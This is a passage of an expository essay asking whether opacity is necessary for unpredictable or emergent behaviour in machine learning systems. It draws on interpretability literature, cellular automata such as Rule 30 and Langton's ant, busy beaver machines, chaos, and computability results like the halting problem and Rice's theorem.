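# Whether opacity is necessary for emergent and unpredictable behaviour in machine learning systems

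## What opacity, emergence and unpredictability mean

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program extracts patterns from data, instead of a programmer writing a rule for every case. Most current systems that translate text, recognise images or hold conversations are made this way. These systems often surprise their builders, and the usual explanation is that they are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) is typical in saying that the behaviour of opaque systems "cannot be as reliably predicted".

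The output of Rule 30, a tiny program, looks random even though its complete rule fits in a table of eight entries. Cases like this have long been a reason to doubt that opacity fully explains surprising behaviour, since someone who knows exactly how a system works can still be surprised by what it does. Whether they refute that explanation depends on what opacity, emergence and prediction mean, and writers on the subject use each word in several senses.

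### Models, weights and training

A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output: a picture of an animal into the animal's name, say, or the start of a sentence into a guess at the next word. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, consists of many small units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by adjustable factors, the weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to the next layer. The weights, with a few similar numbers, are the model's parameters. Training is the search for good values. As Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe it, researchers start from some initial weights, measure how far the network's answers deviate from the correct ones on a set of training examples (the loss),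 and let an algorithm adjust the weights over and over so that the loss falls. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, moves each weight *w* a small step against the slope of the loss *L*:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of each step. After training, the researchers test the network on examples they held back.

This procedure is understood well enough that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it themselves, as Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. The trained network is much harder to understand. A modern language model has tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, whose values come from an enormous number of small corrections rather than from anyone's choice. A person can understand how every correction is made and still be unable to state the rules by which the finished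 network gets from input to output. Duede and Davey attribute this to the large number of dimensions, to nonlinearity (the effects of different inputs do not simply add up) and to the partly random way in which training settles the weights.

### Opacity to whom

People call systems opaque for different reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in a much-cited 2016 paper, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) restates her classification in a survey of the debate. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state knows how its system works but does not disclose it. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque for this reason; judging by its documentation, it is not too complex to understand. The second is lack of technical skill, since published code does not help people who cannot read it. The third is the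 scale and form of learned models, which make them as opaque to experts as to anyone else.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. Paul Humphreys's earlier definition was also relational, and counted a process as opaque to a person who does not know all its relevant elements. If a program rejects a customer's credit card application, the customer may not know why, but the bank could find out. Müller calls this shallow opacity. When the program is a trained neural network, even the analysts do not know why, which is the standard black box problem. Müller reserves "deep opacity" for cases in which the analysts could not know what the system might do, even with their best efforts.

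Surprises that come from secrecy or lack of skill are easy to explain, and disclosure or education can remove them, so they have little bearing on whether opacity is necessary for surprise. The observer who matters has every relevant skill and white-box access, meaning the ability to read every parameter and step of a system.

Having white-box access to a system is still far from understanding it. Duede and Davey show the difference by comparing two ways of using a computer on the same problem. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, by having a computer check 1,834 graphs. The resulting proof was too long for any human to check, but Appel and Haken could in principle say at each point what the program was doing and why, because it carried out their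 own method. Duede and Davey then imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network to tell colourable graphs from uncolourable ones and gives it the same 1,834 graphs. The mathematician can look up any weight in the network, and may even be able to say which graph it is processing, but cannot say how it evaluates that graph. Appel and Haken did know their algorithm, but they still had to run it for more than a month to get the result.

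In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard investigates when a readable model stops being understandable. Søgaard starts with a model that anyone can follow, such as a small decision tree (a nested series of if-then questions), and adds one suspected cause of opacity at a time. Size makes the model impossible to follow, but continuous numbers, nonlinearity and internal variables that stand for nothing familiar do not. No one can follow a decision tree with a million nested questions, even if each question is trivial. Søgaard also makes the bold conjecture that no small model is opaque in this respect. If this is true, small models are the natural place to look for surprises that opacity cannot explain.

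### Degrees of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels of model transparency that researchers still use. Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person be able to work through every calculation by hand in reasonable time, given the input and the model's parameters. Decomposability requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree picks out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data.

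No type of model has these properties automatically. A linear model with a vast number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models meant to be readable, therefore limits the depth of its decision trees. Decomposability can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who interprets that weight on its own may draw the wrong conclusion, even though the whole model is visible.

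Lipton says deep learning lacks "algorithmic transparency" because nobody can guarantee beforehand that the training procedure will work on a new problem. Duede and Davey use the term differently, and say the training of deep networks is transparent because people know the procedure and can explain it. Both are right. People can understand a training procedure well and still be uncertain of its result, which is a modest reason to doubt that surprise always comes from ignorance of the rules.

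Some definitions would settle the question without any evidence about actual systems. If "transparent" meant simulatable, a person could by definition work out a transparent model's response to any given input, so only opaque models could give unpredictable individual responses. Surden and Williams, whom Müller quotes, use "technological opacity" for behaviour that people may find "hard to understand or predict", which makes anything unpredictable opaque by definition. Whether unpredictability requires opacity is an open question only if transparency is defined without reference to prediction. The definition that meets this condition counts a system as transparent if somebody has white-box access to it and an informed person can explain its parts and rules. Appel and Haken's program is transparent in this sense, but a large neural network is not, even with published weights.

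### Emergence

The word "emergence" has an established sense in philosophy and a newer one in research on language models. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the system's rules and starting conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats an example in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

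Neither definition mentions opacity, and emergent behaviour is not always surprising. In the science of complex systems, according to Krakauer and colleagues, the mark of emergence is that a shorter description at a larger scale becomes good enough to predict with. For example, engineers can work out how water flows from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Emergence of this kind makes prediction easier and need not be sudden. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly criticises Wei and colleagues' definition for giving the false impression that only unpredictable abilities are emergent. Whether a transparent system can show emergent behaviour is therefore a separate question from whether an informed observer can fail to anticipate that behaviour.

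### What one may fail to predict

One thing we might want to predict is the outcome of training, meaning which weights, and so which abilities, a network will end up with. Stein and Raidl give several reasons why this is hard to predict, even for designers with full access to the training. Small differences in the initial weights can grow into large ones, each correction depends on the results of earlier ones, and the whole process depends on the training data. Søgaard adds that the order of the examples can matter, so even in a network with only two weights, an expert may be unable to say how the data led to the final values. This difficulty does not depend on the network's size, although size was decisive for whether a person can follow a finished model.

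One can also try to predict how a finished model will respond to a particular input. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy and see, so in one sense the response is predictable. It is harder to predict the response without running the model, or to predict what the model will do across all the inputs that nobody has tried. Lipton notes that image classifiers that did well on ordinary test pictures made mistakes on pictures with changes too slight for a human to notice. Having the weights is not enough to know where such failures will occur.

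A system's behaviour over a long period of use is even harder to predict, because people and other programs respond to it. Lipton describes the credit scores of the US company FICO, which come from logistic regression, a method that converts a weighted sum into a probability. FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this method. Borrowers can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, for example by regularly requesting higher credit limits while spending no more than before. This may make the scores less accurate. An analyst who knows the formula cannot tell from it how many borrowers will do this, and a formula that borrowers can read is, if anything, easier to exploit.

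Predictions differ in detail as well as in target. A prediction may give the value of each weight after training, or only a rough idea of how fast the loss will fall. The latter is a coarse-grained prediction, meaning one that forecasts only a summary of behaviour. A prediction also has to come before the result. Lipton cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals treated those with asthma more aggressively. This explains the result well, but an explanation found after the fact is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the result.

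### Necessary, sufficient and contributing conditions

If opacity is necessary for unpredictable behaviour, no transparent system behaves unpredictably, so a single transparent system that does would refute the claim. If opacity is sufficient, every opaque system behaves unpredictably, so a single opaque system that people can predict would refute that claim. Counterexamples to necessity should be deterministic, because a program that draws lottery numbers may be transparent and unpredictable but shows only that chance is hard to predict.

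Opacity could fail both tests and still contribute to surprises by making them more frequent or harder to avert. Wood and Rebera's remark is a weaker claim of this kind, because it compares how reliably people can predict opaque systems and others. If several things contribute, removing one of them will not be enough. Søgaard makes this point about the causes of opacity, using the example of a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences does not make the book easy to read.

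Crossing transparency with predictability gives four combinations, and there is at least a candidate for each.

| | Observers can predict the behaviour | Observers cannot predict the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent system | How a small decision tree sorts coloured shapes | Whether a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life will grow forever |
| Opaque system | The average error of a language model as its developers scale it up | The size at which language models would begin to pass a test of word meaning |

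Søgaard's decision tree labels red cylinders and blue boxes "1", and red boxes and blue cylinders "0". A reader can take in all four cases at a glance.

Bedau gives an example of a transparent system that observers cannot predict, the Game of Life. It is a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. Bedau asks whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, will grow forever, and answers that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to let it run. The example casts doubt on whether opacity is necessary for unpredictable behaviour, although it does not prove that no shortcut exists.

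The opaque examples come from Wei and colleagues. A language model's loss falls along a regular curve, known as a scaling law, as developers add computing power and data. These curves cover more than seven orders of magnitude. But GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective. A later model of the same general design, with 540 billion parameters, beat chance. Whether this last example fits is debatable, since *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, includes the objection that such sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that smoother measures improve steadily.

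Language models thus appear on both sides of the table, under different questions. The Game of Life would too, because some of its patterns, such as a block of four live cells, never change, so their future is fully predictable. The table sorts pairs of a system and a question about it. A claim that a system is unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it names the question.

An opaque system can also be reliable even when no one can predict its individual outputs. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of opaque machine learning methods for making images of black holes without examining the methods' inner workings, provided that other methods independently check the results. The prediction here is coarse-grained, since it concerns how often the method will be right.

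Evidence tends to be more certain when it comes from systems less like the AI that people use. Anyone can rerun a small program such as the Game of Life or check a proof, but the Game of Life does not learn, and a theorem about all possible programs may have little bearing on those that people build. The dispute is about large language models, but nobody has a transparent copy of one to compare with the original, so observers cannot easily tell how much of a surprise is due to opacity and how much to scale, training data or the choice of test. Learning experiments with inspectable models, studies of human readers and simulations of interacting algorithms fall between these extremes. The claim that opacity is necessary is best tested with the most certain evidence, because one secure counterexample refutes it, however remote from practice. To find out whether opacity makes surprises more common,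 researchers need to study systems that resemble the ones in use.

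## Observed runs of small programs with fully known rules

A cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, is a line or grid of cells that all update at once. The same fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its neighbours. The rule can be read in a minute and involves no chance, so neither hidden mechanisms nor randomness can explain a surprising run.

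### Rule 30

Rule 30 works on an endless line of cells, each black (1) or white (0). The new colour of a cell depends on three cells in the line above: the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so the complete rule has eight entries:

| Cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
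| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, writes the same rule as a formula, in which ∨ means "or" and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both":

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ (*x*ᵢ ∨ *x*ᵢ₊₁)

Suppose the line starts with a single black cell. The cell below it has 010 above it and becomes black. Its two neighbours have 001 and 100 above them and become black too. One row later the centre cell has 111 above it, so it turns white. The first rows, with the centre cell in bold and the white cells outside the pattern left out, are:

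| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1**1**1 |
| 2 | 11**0**01 |
| 3 | 110**1**111 |
| 4 | 1100**1**0001 |

Stephen Wolfram, who has studied Rule 30 for about forty years, at first assumed that such a simple rule must make a simple pattern. It does not. The left side of the pattern settles into stripes, but much of the rest looks random, including the centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about this column:

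1. Does it stay non-periodic forever, or does it at some point begin to repeat?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does finding the *n*th cell take at least about *n* steps of computation?

All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an independent project on the problem. The column does not become periodic in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. No run, however long, can settle the first two questions, because the column's behaviour could change later. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays one colour for at least a million.

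The third question bears most directly on prediction. Running Rule 30 to step *n* takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, and a shortcut would let people skip most of them. Some irregular sequences have shortcuts. The centre column of another of Wolfram's automata is the Thue–Morse sequence, which never becomes periodic, yet its *n*th term depends only on whether *n*, written in binary, contains an odd number of 1s. No comparable shortcut is known for Rule 30, and *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out small ones of this kind. A finite machine that reads the binary digits of *n*, starting from the last, and outputs the *n*th cell would need at least 8,191 internal states, compared with two for Thue–Morse. Other kinds of shortcut remain possible, so Rule 30 is unpredictable so far only in the sense that nobody has found one.

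Mathematicians can predict some things about Rule 30 without running it. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Condrey proved that no column can settle permanently on one colour if the starting row has a finite number of black cells. If all the black cells in that row lie within *w* cells of a column (for *w* of at least 1), the column can keep its starting colour for at most *w* + 2 rows, counting the first. The proof depends on the "or" in Rule 30's formula, and fails for a similar rule without it. Reading the rule helps with prediction, but so far not enough to answer Wolfram's questions. Mathematicians still don't know even whether the centre column ends up alternating between black and white.

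### The R pentomino

The R pentomino, the five-cell Game of Life pattern that Bedau asked about, is a vertical line of three live cells with one more to the left of the middle cell and one to the right of the top cell. On the first step, the middle cell dies because it has four live neighbours, and two dead cells come alive because each has exactly three. There are then six live cells, and seven after the next step. When Martin Gardner presented the game in *Scientific American* in 1970, its inventor, John Conway, had followed the pattern for 460 steps and did not know how it would end.

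Computers have since completed the run. At step 69 the pattern releases its first glider, a group of five cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The irregular changes end at step 1,103, leaving 116 live cells. These form six gliders moving away, four blinkers (lines of three cells that flip between horizontal and vertical), and several small patterns that never change. The number of live cells therefore stops growing, but the area they span keeps growing because the gliders continue to move outward.

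It isn't obvious from the rules of the Game of Life that the R pentomino will settle into a predictable pattern at step 1,103. After that, its behaviour is trivial to predict. A million steps later, each glider will be 250,000 cells further along its diagonal. A computer can also simulate the first 1,103 steps in a fraction of a second. If simulation counts as prediction, the R pentomino is perfectly predictable. It is a counterexample to the claim that unpredictability requires opacity only if a prediction has to be made without simulation.

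### Langton's ant

Langton's ant, which Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, moves on an infinite grid of white and black cells. At each step it turns right on a white cell or left on a black one, flips the cell's colour, and moves forward one cell. If the grid starts all white, the first four steps take the ant around a small square to its starting cell, which is now black, so it turns left for the first time.

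*How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) describes a run of Langton's ant in which the trail has rotational symmetry for about 500 steps. The ant then wanders erratically until around step 10,000, when it suddenly begins to repeat a 104-step cycle that carries it away along a diagonal forever. Researchers call this the highway. How long the ant wanders depends on the starting grid. *Ants on the highway* (2024) reports that with a single black cell placed within three cells of the ant, the wandering mostly lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

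Every simulation from a finite pattern has ended in a highway, but nobody has proved that every such pattern must lead to one. Mathematicians have proved the weaker result that, from any starting grid, the ant eventually leaves every finite region. Etse puts limits on how long this takes. While the ant stays inside a region of *d* cells, the same colouring of the region can never occur twice, so it must leave within 2^*d* steps. For a grid of two rows and *n* columns, the exact maximum is 6(*n* − 1) steps, so the ant can stay in a two-by-ten grid for at most 54.

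Anahí Gajardo, Andrés Moreira and Eric Goles also proved that the ant can carry out any computation, given suitable starting colours, so no algorithm can answer every question about its path. But *Complexity of Langton's Ant* points out that if the highway conjecture is true, one can answer any question about the ant's path from a finite starting pattern by running it until the highway appears, since its path after that is easy to work out.

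Langton's ant is the clearest example here that emergent behaviour need not be unpredictable. The highway is a large-scale regularity that is hard to guess from the rule, but it also makes the ant predictable. Someone who has watched earlier runs can forecast that a highway will form, though not when or in which direction.

### Busy beavers and Antihydra

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a few internal states and an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, the machine reads one cell and follows a table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (left or right), and the next state, or an instruction to halt. The busy beaver problem is to find the machine that runs longest before halting, among all machines with a given number of states that start on a tape of 0s.

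A five-state machine has only ten table entries. In September 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, it took until 2024 to prove that no five-state machine runs longer before halting. Each table entry has 21 possible values (twenty combinations of symbol, direction and next state, or halting), so there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, possible tables. The proof was harder than running the 1989 machine because it had to show that every other machine either halts no later or runs forever, and no finite run can show directly that a machine never halts.

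The record for six states was 436 steps in 1964. The machine that has held it since June 2025 runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of exponents made of eight tens, and the full expression is a tower of tens whose height is another tower, whose height in turn is 10↑↑8. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation. Nobody will ever watch this machine halt, but people know that it does because they read its program and worked out what it computes.

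The six-state problem was still unsolved in November 2026. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, counts 1,618 machines that researchers had not yet been able to classify as halting or non-halting. The best known is Antihydra. Its behaviour comes down to two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, which start at 8 and 0. The blog post *Claude Gemini And Me Go Hunt The Busy Beaver* (2025) gives the procedure in a few lines of code:

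- If *a* is even, add 2 to *b*. If *a* is odd, subtract 1 from *b*.
- Add half of *a*, rounded down, to *a*.
- Halt if *b* reaches −1. Otherwise repeat.

The first ten values of *a* are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and 303. Seven are even and three are odd, so *b* is then 7 × 2 − 3 = 11. Antihydra halts only if the odd values at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

It looks very unlikely that *b* will ever reach −1. If odd and even values of *a* came up like tosses of a fair coin, we could calculate the chance *q* that *b* ever falls one below its present level. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall three levels, so *q* = ½ + ½*q*³. Since *b* tends to rise, the relevant solution is *q* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To get from 11 to −1, *b* must fall twelve levels, and 0.618¹² is about 0.3%. The longer Antihydra runs, the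 higher *b* is likely to be and the smaller this chance becomes. Most people would bet that Antihydra runs forever, and that is a reasonable prediction. But the values of *a* are not coin tosses, and nobody knows how to prove that they never produce the necessary run of odd numbers.

Antihydra's history helps to separate understanding a system from predicting it. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, a contributor called mxdys reported the machine's random-looking behaviour on 28 June 2024, when people had its complete table but didn't know what it was computing. Another contributor, Racheline, soon found the arithmetic. Anyone who can add and halve can now follow Antihydra and explain every part of it, but nobody has proved whether it halts. If lack of understanding had been the whole obstacle, finding the arithmetic should have removed it. Defining understanding to require a proof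 of what Antihydra will do would again settle the question in advance.

Cases like these don't show how often transparent systems surprise informed people. Busy beaver champions are by definition the most extreme of trillions of machines, and Rule 30 stands out among 256 similar rules, most of which die out, repeat or make neat nested patterns. None of these programs learn, so their runs can't show whether training favours regular behaviour or adds surprises of its own.

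### The logistic map

Chaos is a more familiar reason why known rules can fail to give predictions. The logistic map is a one-line formula that turns a number between 0 and 1 into another:

*x* → *r* · *x* · (1 − *x*)

At *r* = 4 it is chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting value grow quickly. A start of 0.51 gives 4 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.9996, and a start of 0.52 gives 0.9984. The two runs then separate:

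| Step | Start 0.51 | Start 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51000 | 0.52000 |
| 1 | 0.99960 | 0.99840 |
| 2 | 0.00160 | 0.00639 |
| 5 | 0.09896 | 0.35681 |
| 10 | 0.53049 | 0.99577 |

The cause is different from anything in Rule 30 or Antihydra, because at *r* = 4 the logistic map has a shortcut. If *x* = sin²*θ*, the next value is 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*). Each step simply doubles the angle, so the value after *n* steps is

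*x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿ*θ*)

and one can go straight to step *n* without computing the steps between. Doubling the angle also doubles any error in it. An observer who measures the starting angle to ten decimal places has lost track of *x* after about 33 steps, since 2³³ is close to ten billion. Better measurement helps only a little, as each extra decimal place buys three or four more steps.

The logistic map is unpredictable because the observer does not know exactly where it starts. The difficulty goes away if the start is set to exactly 51/100 rather than measured. Someone could argue that this ignorance of the starting point is a kind of opacity, but that argument does not apply to the discrete programs Rule 30 and Antihydra. The observer knows exactly that Rule 30 starts from one black cell and Antihydra from the pair 8 and 0, and still has no known shortcut to the answer.

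### Predicting at a coarser scale

Even a chaotic system can have predictable overall behaviour. For almost every starting value, the logistic map at *r* = 4 spends a third of its time below ¼, a third above ¾ and a third in between. Wolfram had suggested that many cellular automata are computationally irreducible, roughly meaning that no method gets to the result much faster than running them. In *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld argued that such automata could still be predictable, because people seldom need every detail.

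They divided the cells of an automaton *A* into blocks of *N*, and looked for a way *P* of summarising each block as one coarse cell, together with a new rule *B* for the coarse cells, such that

*P*(*A*ᴺ(*a*)) = *B*(*P*(*a*))

for every starting line *a*. On the left, one runs the original rule for *N* steps and then summarises. On the right, one summarises first and then runs the new rule for a single step. If the two always agree, anyone who wants only the summary can forget the original automaton. The match has to be exact, so an approximate or usually correct summary would not have counted.

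Coarse-graining succeeds for Rule 146, which makes a cell black when the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, and whose patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and called a coarse cell black only if all three were black. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black. A solid black region therefore loses one coarse cell from each side at every coarse step, which is three steps of Rule 146. A run of fifteen black cells that fills five blocks shrinks to three blocks, then one, then none, in nine steps of Rule 146. This forecast is certain, although the fine detail around the region remains irregular.

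Israeli and Goldenfeld (2005), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules in Rule 30's family. One is Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves forward if the space ahead is empty. They grouped Rule 184's cells in pairs and recorded only how many cars each pair held. The resulting three-colour automaton tracks traffic jams, empty road and flowing traffic without following individual cars.

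The count of 240 overstates the result, because some of the coarse versions are nearly as complicated as the originals and nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. The only rule in the family that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible was Rule 110, which can carry out any computation. They found a fully predictable summary of it, but the summary records only whether a block is 01010, a sequence that can appear in the starting line but that Rule 110 never produces. The forecast is correct but doesn't help anyone find out what Rule 110 is computing.

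Rule 30 was among the 16 rules for which they found no coarse version. They suspected that their computers were too slow to search large enough blocks, and argued that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. They may be right, but such a description might not cover anything people want to know. Some questions, such as whether Antihydra halts, also have no detail to discard because the answer is only yes or no.

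## Mathematical proofs about predicting a program from its code

Nobody has found a shortcut for Rule 30, but one may still exist. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer some other questions about programs, and that no fast general method can answer others. In most of these proofs the predictor has the program's complete code, so ignorance of the code cannot explain its failure.

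### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. The usual modern version of the proof builds a program that does the opposite of whatever the predictor says:

1. Suppose there is a program *H* that takes the code of any program *P* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly answers whether *P* halts on *x*.
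2. Code is text, so a program can take its own code as input.
3. Write a program *D* that takes the code of any program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* halts when given its own code.
4. If *H* answers "halts", *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* halts.
5. Run *D* on its own code. If *H* answers that *D* halts, *D* loops forever. If *H* answers that *D* runs forever, *D* halts. *H* is wrong either way, so no such *H* can exist.

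*H* is given all of *D*'s code, which consists of a copy of *H* with a few lines around it. How *D* works is easy to explain.

The proof shows that every method fails on some program, but other methods may still predict that program correctly. For example, if *D* is built from a real program that always answers but is sometimes wrong, an onlooker can run that flawed predictor on *D*, read its answer, and know that *D* will do the opposite. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, stresses this limit and notes that several methods could each predict a broad class of programs correctly, and that scientists rarely need one method for everything.

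One consequence of Turing's result comes closer to showing that a single program is unpredictable. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that for every formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof) that proves no falsehoods, some machine runs forever without the system being able to prove that it does. Otherwise, one could decide whether any machine halts by running it while listing all the system's proofs, since eventually either the machine would halt or a proof that it never does would appear. Mathematicians may still have good reasons to believe that the machine runs forever, and it may be provable from stronger axioms.

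The same limit applies to systems that weren't designed to be unpredictable. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) gives the example of the Game of Life, where no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. He proved that no algorithm can decide for every program, from its code, whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

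Suppose, for example, that a checker could read any program and determine whether it ever outputs the number 7. To find out whether a program *P* halts on input *x*, we could write a program *Q* that ignores its own input, runs *P* on *x*, and then outputs 7. *Q* outputs 7 if *P* halts on *x*, and otherwise outputs nothing. Checking *Q* would therefore determine whether *P* halts on *x*, which Turing showed no program can do in every case. Rice's proof uses the same construction with other behaviour in place of outputting 7.

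Rice's theorem, like Turing's, holds even when the checker has the full code. But many predictions remain possible. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or how the program behaves within a time limit. To learn whether a program outputs 7 in its first thousand steps on a given input, one can run it for a thousand steps. Programmers can also use restricted languages in which every program halts, or write a program together with a proof of what it does. Rice's theorem is a serious obstacle to judging arbitrary code, but much less of one to writing code that others can check.

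### Predictors that see only the output

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) applied the same trick to a predictor that does not have the code. The predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and guesses each digit before seeing it. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor in the same way.

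For every predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. A program can produce this sequence by computing the predictor's guess at each point and writing down the other digit. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit will get every digit of 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 wrong. The program consists of the predictor plus a few lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of at least about *n*. If it were much simpler, the sequence it always gets wrong would be among those it can supposedly learn.

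The theorem concerns learning *all* sequences up to a given complexity. A simple predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s, even though that sequence is far more complex than the predictor. Someone who has the code that generates a sequence can predict it perfectly by running the code. The theorem therefore does not show that transparent systems are unpredictable, and if anything shows how much an observer loses by not having the code.

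Legg's theorem also has little bearing on sequences that people could generate in practice. He showed that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th digit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. It tries all programs of up to *n* digits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and copies the first whose output matches the sequence so far. Only sequences that are extremely slow to compute require a complex predictor. But the simple predictor is too slow to use, since guessing a digit after seeing only 100 could take it about 2²⁰² (6 × 10⁶⁰) steps.

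Another of Legg's results does concern reading code. Every consistent formal system has a complexity threshold above which nobody can use the system to prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity, although such predictors exist. Legg estimated that this threshold is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of system. A mathematician could therefore have a predictor's whole program and still be unable to prove, from those axioms, how much it can learn.

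### A definition of computational irreducibility

Turing, Rice and Legg put no limit on how long a predictor can run. Computational irreducibility, by contrast, concerns speed: a process is irreducible if nothing can predict its outcome faster than running it. Wolfram described the idea without defining it precisely, and Zwirn and Delahaye showed why a precise definition is hard to find.

It would be too strict to require that every method pass through exactly the same states as the process. One can compute Rule 30 by swapping black and white in the starting row, running the rule adjusted to match (Rule 135), and swapping the colours back at the end. This method never has to write down Rule 30's own intermediate rows, but nobody would call it a shortcut. It would be too loose to consider only one value of *n*, because for any single *n* there is a very fast program that just prints the answer.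 Zwirn and Delahaye therefore define irreducibility for a whole sequence of states *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3) and so on, as follows:

1. An enumerating machine is a program that gets to *f*(*n*) by writing down all the earlier states in order. Let *T*(*n*) be the time that the fastest such machine takes.
2. Another program approximates an enumerating machine if it writes down intermediate results *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, and a fixed helper program can quickly convert each *r*ᵢ into the true state *f*(*i*). "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible compared with *T*(*n*)/*n*, the average time per state.
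3. The process is computationally irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) for all *n* approximates an enumerating machine in this way.

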